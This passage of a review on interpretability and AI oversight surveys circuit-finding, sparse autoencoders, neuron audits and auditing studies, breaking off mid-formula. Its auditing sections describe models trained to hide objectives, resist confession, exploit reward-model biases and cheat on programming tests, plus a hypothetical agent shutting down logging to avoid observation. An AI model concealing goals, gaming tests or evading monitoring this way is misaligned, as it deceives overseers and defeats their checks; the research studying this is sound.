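Looking for structure that models share is a poor way to find the problems that worry overseers most. If one model out of ten has learned to divert payments, the other nine don't have the mechanism responsible.

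Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it may be. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 when the networks can't be distinguished by similarity.

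One test of the method used transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms were based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

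The method could save auditors a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model might also apply to a large one. But it starts from a circuit that someone has already found, so any doubt about that circuit extends to the explanation of the large model. It also assumes that a linear map can convert between the activations of networks that have the same algorithm.

### A unique description that people can't read

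Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, look for something that the model alone determines. Sparse autoencoders give different features when researchers change the random seed or dictionary size. Dhor and Chen attribute this to the training objective, which treats each layer separately from the layers before and after it.

Dhor and Chen treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time and choose functions of the activations that a single matrix can carry from each layer to the next. The eigenvalues of this matrix, which describe how patterns grow, shrink or rotate from layer to layer, stay the same however one rewrites those functions. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues can be estimated with an error that shrinks like 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. The estimates converged in all three language models they tried, and at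 the predicted rate in one of them, Qwen3-8B-Base.

This is uniqueness in the statistician's sense, assuming the chosen functions are closed, meaning that moving to the next layer never takes them outside the set. But a list of eigenvalues isn't an algorithm that a person can follow. Dhor and Chen write that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The patterns associated with the eigenvalues were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effects of removing parts of the computation for indirect object identification. Their test for whether two models share a structure also classified two models with the same architecture but different training seeds as distinct. An overseer might use the eigenvalues to notice that a model has changed, but would need another way to find out what had changed.

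### Oversight without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique, and asking only that it predict a model's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This position assumes that people can say in advance what they want an explanation for, and can test it in conditions similar enough to those in which they will use it.

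Several kinds of oversight don't require researchers to agree on which interpretation of a mechanism is correct. Suppose they find a direction in a model's activations that becomes active before the model sabotages a task, but disagree about whether it represents "nobody is checking" or "this is not a test". They can still use it as an alarm, as long as it keeps working on new cases. They also don't need to resolve such disagreements to steer a model, if the side effects are acceptable, or to show that a payments assistant contains a mechanism for theft.

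Removing a mechanism is harder. If a network has 85 circuits that can each do a job, deleting one may change nothing, and a developer who thought it was the only one would wrongly believe the mechanism was gone. Developers can partly check this by testing the model after the deletion, but then they are relying on behaviour again. To rule a mechanism out, they would have to know that no other interpretation of the same activations contains it.

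Uniqueness may matter most when explaining a model's motives. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a logging program during a long task. Its activations might fit both an algorithm that frees memory when the computer is slow and one that avoids being observed. Either algorithm would shut down the program, because the computer was slow and the program was recording the agent. An investigator has to find a case where the two algorithms would act differently, such as a slow computer that is also running a program that uses just as much memory but doesn't record the agent, and see which program the agent shuts down.

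Overseers don't need to narrow the candidates to one if every algorithm that fits the evidence implies the same answer to the question they care about, just as all the readings of an XOR network agree on its output. Checking this requires a list of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues could make one because their networks had only a handful of neurons, but finding even one smallest circuit can be infeasible in a large network. For large models, a less complete check is to have one team propose an algorithm and a second team try to build a rival that fits the same data. If the second team succeeds, the two algorithms will usually predict different results for some new input or intervention, which researchers can then test.

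## Evidence on whether recovery works in large models

Researchers have to recover an algorithm from a large model before they can argue about which one it uses. They began with a small model and a task that a person could solve by a short, obvious procedure.

### Two circuits found by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". It scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. A person could list the names, cross out any that appears twice and give the one that is left. The model's attention heads do something similar:

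1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Some induction heads give the same signal, although their usual job is to predict the next token.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this record to the end of the text, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads at the end of the text therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

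The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, including several supporting types. When the researchers fixed all the other heads at their average outputs, the gap between the two names' scores was still 87% of its normal size.

A circuit can reach 87% and still omit parts of the mechanism because of self-repair. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, as backup heads took over. They therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, to see whether the two suffered equally. For random sets of heads they did. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal affected the two very differently, by up to 87% of the normal gap. (The match with the other 87% is a coincidence.)

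The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

Even so, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

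Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger. They studied how it finds the letter that goes with the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows which answer is right. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test. A 7-billion-parameter version did little better than guessing, so they couldn't have studied this skill there.

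Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Some heads earlier in the circuit carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without loss.

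Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item". As expected, changing the punctuation between the answers or deleting the prompt's opening sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the familiar letters. They summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but they warn that its variable names are only approximately right and that it may not predict what happens with labels like "12CD".

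The methods for locating important components therefore worked on a much larger model. Working out what those components represent was harder. Seven researchers spent what Hendrycks and Hiscott describe as months on it, and their result covers one step of one skill.

### Five features in two neurons

Both studies focused on attention heads and left the MLPs largely unexplained. Researchers had found individual neurons hard to interpret, and many blamed superposition.

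A layer with only two neurons can represent five topics by giving each topic its own direction in a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbouring directions.

| Topic | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tax | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Volcanoes | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Opera | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read a topic, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that topic's entry in the table and adds the results. A text about cooking gives a reading of 1 for cooking, 0.31 for chess and opera, and −0.81 for tax and volcanoes. The other four readings are *interference*. The next layer can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves only cooking.

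The method fails on a text about cooking and tax. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, so the readings are 0.19 for cooking, 0.19 for tax and 0.62 for chess. The next layer detects chess and misses both real topics. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, describes the same kind of error with five concepts on two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

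If each topic appears in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, a given pair appears together in only one text in ten thousand. The network can therefore represent five topics with two neurons and make only rare mistakes. But a researcher who looks only at neuron 1 will find that cooking, chess and opera all activate it, and may see no connection between them.

Real topics aren't independent, and this can affect how networks represent them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. The networks often gave related words similar directions, especially when trained with weight decay or forced to compress heavily. Interference between related words can help, because "December" is evidence that "Christmas" is also present. The months formed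 a circle, as they do in language models. Features that share neurons may therefore be related, whereas the standard account expects them to be unrelated.

Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, but the evidence for it in any given model is often indirect. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that a layer with fewer dimensions than features could work by several mechanisms, so counting dimensions doesn't show that it computes in superposition. The paper also warns against relying on averages, because in a large enough layer the average share of wrong results can be below 10⁻²¹ while the layer still fails on most inputs.

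### What sparse autoencoders leave out

If the five topics rarely occur together, a researcher who sees only the two neurons can still find the five directions, because most texts will lie along one of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to do this for thousands or millions of features at once, and by 2024 they had used them on some of the largest models of the time.

Sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of a model's activations leave out a lot, and nobody had described what was missing when OpenAI researchers measured the loss in GPT-4 in 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of the model. When they replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

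Learned features can also mislead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these features suffer from splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature doesn't activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might be inactive on "short" because another feature already represents that word. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss those cases without knowing it.

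Some of what is missing may be too rare for any dictionary to capture. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a way to trace this in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

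1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the real model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends, and keep these attention patterns fixed from then on.
3. At each layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output. They add the difference back as an *error node*, so that the stand-in gives exactly the model's own answer on this prompt.
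4. With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a constant. A computer can therefore calculate every connection.
5. They delete the features and connections that matter least to the answer, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut too.

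An error node has no label and no inputs. It represents a contribution that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and the graph can't show what produced it. If much of the influence on an answer comes through error nodes, the graph's explanation of that answer is incomplete, and reading the labelled features more carefully won't fix this.

Attribution graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because they hold those patterns fixed. In the sentence about Mary and John, the main thing to explain is why the name-mover heads attend to Mary, but an attribution graph would show only what happens after they do.

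Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successful cases. Reading a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, one person would need about 15 years to read graphs for the 10,000 invented invoices in the earlier payments assistant example. At a one-quarter success rate, that person would understand about 2,500 of them.

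### A return to neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and add errors of their own, so some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by using the MLP's output, where a second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

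Researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of this preference, and it almost vanished without them. The count leaves out the attention heads, which must carry information from the noun to the verb.

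The search is automatic and takes little compute. It needs only one backward pass through the model, which traces influence from the answer back to each neuron. Most of the human work is now in interpreting the circuit. Two hundred neurons are a lot to interpret for a choice between singular and plural, which Schiffman could control with a single direction. The mechanism looks more or less compact depending on the units researchers use to describe it.

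Arora and colleagues also ran a version of the test with cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire dated 15 October 2026. He co-authored *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cats and cars famous, and helped propose superposition as an explanation for such neurons, but the essay argues that the field misread this evidence. According to *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, he thinks most apparent mixtures come from *recursive generalization*, in which a developing neuron branches out from its original meaning into related ones. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone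 who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

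The V-shape account is better than an invented label because it predicts the neuron's response to new images. The Hindustan Times reports that a fox's face activates the neuron, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. Almost any two things have something in common, so a clever enough observer could invent a shared meaning for an arbitrary mixture, but that label would probably fail such tests. Cammarata describes another neuron, in a frontier language model, that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. He decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words too.

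### Why 1.7% and 90% don't compare

In 2023 Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main meaning. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two.) About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

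The 1.7% comes from a much stricter test. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes it, the 2023 project had GPT-4 describe each neuron and then use the description to predict the neuron's activity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The new audits test whether a neuron has one main function, allowing for small offshoots and some unrelated weak activity.

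A neuron can easily pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose its activation is 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same reason, and 1 on a fifth of all other tokens, for various other reasons. A single label fits every strong activation, but even a perfect description of when those occur would account for less than 40% of the variance, because the weak activations are so common.

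Cammarata also now works with much better AI tools. For the 90% figure, the model and the unit of counting are different too. The 1.7% and 70% figures concern the same model, but the difference between them combines a real improvement in understanding with a change in the definition of success. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, which matters far less than how the judges decided what counts as one meaning. The judges would also need to assess neurons from an untrained copy of the model, since Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can seem just as easy to describe as those from trained networks.

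IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. He also worries that correctly labelled neurons could still do something dangerous in combination. Steven Boykey Sidley of Rhodes University objects that the findings haven't been peer reviewed. Others were much more enthusiastic, and one OpenAI employee called the essay possibly "a major moment in scientific history". Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and has promised a technical companion paper.

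In separate work, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easily a judge could recognise what activates a neuron. For the strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as clear as transcoder features. Over the full range of activations, they were noticeably less clear, and the texts that activated a neuron fell into several groups that each made sense. The first result partly supports Cammarata's case, and the second partly supports Nanda's. Which result matters more depends on how much the weak activations affect what the model does.

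Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations in each MLP and adjusted the result with a single trained matrix. This reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

They also found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, these typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in later layers. The other features were much less stable across random seeds. When two transcoders with 32,000 features each were trained from different seeds, about 9,800 features had a close match, and about 7,600 of these were near-copies of neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. This is a further reason to doubt that the features in a large dictionary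 are the only ones that fit.

Neurons do worse on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase in 76% of cases, but this almost never happened for single neurons. If a model represents such phrases separately, it must use combinations of neurons, and labels for individual neurons wouldn't reveal them. So even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, some features may be in superposition.

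### From labels to an algorithm

Even correct labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would not explain how the model computes one neuron's activation from others, just as the names of a program's variables do not explain how the program computes one variable from another. The model has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, so there are about 46 billion possible direct connections from neurons in one layer to neurons in later ones.

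To get from labels to a known algorithm, researchers would have to choose a behaviour, find the neurons that affect it, and trace the connections between them, including the attention heads that move information from one word to another. From this they could write down a procedure and use it to predict the neurons' activations on new inputs. Finally, they would change the value of one step and check whether the later steps and the answer change as the procedure predicts.

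Labelling can succeed when a later stage fails. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the neurons that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic but couldn't reliably predict its mistakes. Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem in GPT-2 small. They could state a three-step algorithm but didn't understand what the MLPs contribute to it.

Cammarata expects the later stages to get easier as more neurons are labelled, as in a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where every solved part constrains the parts around it. He even suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding one fuzzy concept, such as deception, among unlabelled neurons. This is plausible, since a neuron's label ought to agree with the labels of the neurons that feed into it. Researchers could test it by hiding some labels and measuring how well they can recover them from the neighbouring neurons. Cammarata calls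 it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what the field needs.

### Training models to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI, including Leo Gao, tried to avoid the problem by training models differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This makes the model's circuits much easier to read than those in ordinary models.

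One of their circuits determines how to close a Python string, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron activates on both single and double quotation marks, and a second neuron distinguishes between the two. An attention head at the end of the string uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow this process by reading the weights directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

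On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply matrices full of non-zero numbers. For a model of a given size, a larger share of zero weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

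No company is likely to pay a hundred times more for a readable version of its best model. The method could still be useful for studying a small model in full, as biologists study a simple organism. The researchers also report early attempts to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could learn about the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. Readers would have to trust that connection, which is also an approximation.

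### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activations, which depend on the texts that researchers run through it. *Parameter decomposition* works on the weights instead. It rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices of the same size:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training optimizes a set of pieces so that they add up to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and only a few are needed for any one input. For example, if the model is completing a sentence about the capital of France, removing the pieces that handle Portuguese verbs or chess moves should not change its answer. Each piece is then a candidate mechanism, and the pieces needed for an input show which mechanisms the model used.

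Decomposing a model's weights has an advantage over transcoders for ruling out a mechanism. The pieces add up to the model's weights, so any hidden mechanism must be somewhere among them, even if nobody ran a text that activates it. However, the decomposition is also trained on particular texts, so a mechanism that none of them activates might be scattered over many pieces.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the method, which initially required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced both problems. Both papers tested the method mostly on toy networks for which the researchers already knew the right decomposition, and it recovered the intended mechanisms. These results are evidence that the method can find the right answer in simple cases, but they give little indication of how it would perform on a model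 the size of Chinchilla.

### Letting AI systems do the analysis

No team of people could interpret hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so any account of a whole model will depend on automated labels. *Circuit Insights* reports that most work on automated labeling builds on the 2023 project that produced the 1.7% figure. One later method first sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups, and it consistently outperformed earlier ones. This suggests that a single description of a neuron is often not enough. AI systems now also help to choose what to study. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced which neurons in Gemma 3 27B are involved in expressing distress, they used Claude Haiku to select the relevant ones from a larger pool.

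More autonomous AI agents plan and run their own experiments on a model. To measure how often such an agent is wrong, researchers need to test it on circuits they already know, but the best-known circuits are widely described online. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for indirect object identification from the published literature and identifies individual attention heads by number. An agent built on such a model could score well on this circuit without discovering anything.

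GPT-5's answer also contains mistakes that a score based on naming the right heads might miss. It credits the original study to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. More importantly, it describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the score of the subject's name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads act on the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to the subject. Removing the name-mover heads would have different effects under the two accounts. A good test of an agent would therefore use an unpublished circuit and check the agent's predictions as well as its list of components.

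Even a low error rate would make long explanations unreliable. If an agent labels neurons correctly 95% of the time, it will mislabel about 10 of the 200 neurons in Llama's circuit for subject-verb agreement. If an explanation depends on a chain of 20 labels and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. Contradictions between related labels can expose some of these errors, which is part of Cammarata's case for labelling everything. But an agent that makes the same mistake throughout a network may produce labels that are consistent but wrong.

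### Measurements on the largest models

It is tempting to line up the percentages from these studies and look for a trend. They measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | Behaviour | Reported share | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Choosing between two names | 87% of the gap between the names' scores | Five researchers |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Finding the letter of a known answer | 80% of the positive direct effect on the letter | Seven researchers, over months |
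| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing a singular or plural verb | Almost all of the gap between the verbs' scores | Automatic search, then reading about 200 neurons |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Answering one prompt at a time | Satisfying insight for about 25% of the prompts tried | A few hours per prompt |
| Cammarata's audit | Qwen3-32B | None in particular | One main job for about 90% of neuron poles | Many months, with AI tools |

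None of these percentages is a share of everything the model does. The highest ones come from narrow tasks that the researchers chose, or from labels that don't yet explain any behaviour. The quarter of prompts that gave a satisfying insight comes closest to a success rate for recovery in a commercial model, but the prompts tested weren't a random sample of what people ask Claude, and a satisfying insight is much less than a full algorithm.

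Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4 are also far behind the best current models. Cammarata says he found similar results to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but has left the details for the companion paper. If these results hold up, they will show that researchers can label the neurons of a very large model. Today's models also reason at length and use tools, so a single task may involve many thousands of tokens. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words already takes hours, so nobody could read one for every step of such a task.

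Evidence is mixed on whether recovery is harder in larger models. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and found that the heads affecting the answer behaved in more complicated ways than the smaller model's name-mover heads. But Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in Gemma 4 26B, which has far more neurons because it divides its work among many separate MLPs, called experts. Single neurons in that model matched specific two-word phrases in 20% of cases, compared with almost none in ordinary models. Larger models may therefore have parts that are easier to name, but many more of them to fit together.

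## Evidence on whether looking inside improves oversight

Overseers may not need to understand how all the parts of a large model fit together if a few labelled parts reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

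An overseer could get three things from a model's internals. An *algorithm* would explain how the model arrives at an action. A *variable* is a single quantity that the model computes and then uses, such as whether the current conversation is a test. A *readable signal* correlates with something the overseer cares about, but the model may not use it. Signals are much easier to get than algorithms, so when looking inside a model improves oversight, it matters which of the three was needed.

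### Audits with a known answer

Researchers usually measure whether internal tools help by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. They differed in whether they could examine its internals or only question it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

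Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They fine-tuned each model from Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

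The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, usually with one additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for every model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all behavioural:

- *Text completion* (58.0%) drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
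- *User sampling* (53.2%) has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- *Prefilling* (51.6%) forces the model's reply to begin with chosen words.

These figures are for versions of the techniques in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

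The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, a tool that changes activations to make a model more honest, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained with the weaker method not to confess, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. The honesty tool hurt performance everywhere, with a success rate of 22.3%, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

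Some models express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, where it used features for AI governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and text completion and prefilling, which don't require looking inside the model, led to 15 each.

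The investigator also often failed to use good evidence. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming problems in such a model, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap* and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Their results measure how useful the tools were to a fairly small AI model, and a human expert might get more out of the same features.

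Text completion, the best behavioural tool, may also have succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and these models had learned to continue such documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

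Behavioural tools don't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which questioning models was not enough for auditors to find the ones that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. In another study, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Developers could make this comparison themselves, because they have both versions of the model.

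### A plain probe against a sparse autoencoder

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on recognising when a user wants to do harm, a task that required no planted fault. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to rely on the user's intent, while an ordinary probe might learn accidental patterns in the training examples and fail on new ones. The comparison helped to turn Google DeepMind's researchers away from sparse autoencoders.

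The researchers used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. To see how well the detectors generalised, the researchers tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts.

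The researchers measured a detector's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training prompts. A detector that combined about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

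Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder's reconstruction omits relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new prompts. On the new prompts, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Another possible explanation is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few features, even in a perfect dictionary.

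The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the detectors, so the ordinary probe benefited from the autoencoder too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors gives no consistent improvement.

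Goodfire objects that such evaluations have mostly used clearly defined tasks, good labels, and similar training and test data, so they may understate how useful sparse autoencoders are in practice. The objection applies less to DeepMind's test than to most, because its researchers deliberately changed the kinds of prompt between training and testing. But they did have good labels, and they note that sparse autoencoders have sometimes had an advantage when many labels are wrong.

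The probe gives only a readable signal, but that may be enough for a monitor, and running a probe takes very little compute. DeepMind compared its probe only with other internal methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probe would add to a second language model that reads the same prompts. Even an excellent detector gives many false alarms when real cases are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the probe wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

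### Words a model is ready to say

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, that lists whatever concepts a model seems to be working with. At each layer, it scores every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

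A small change to the activations at one layer passes through the later layers and makes the model more likely to write some words and less likely to write others. The size of this effect depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

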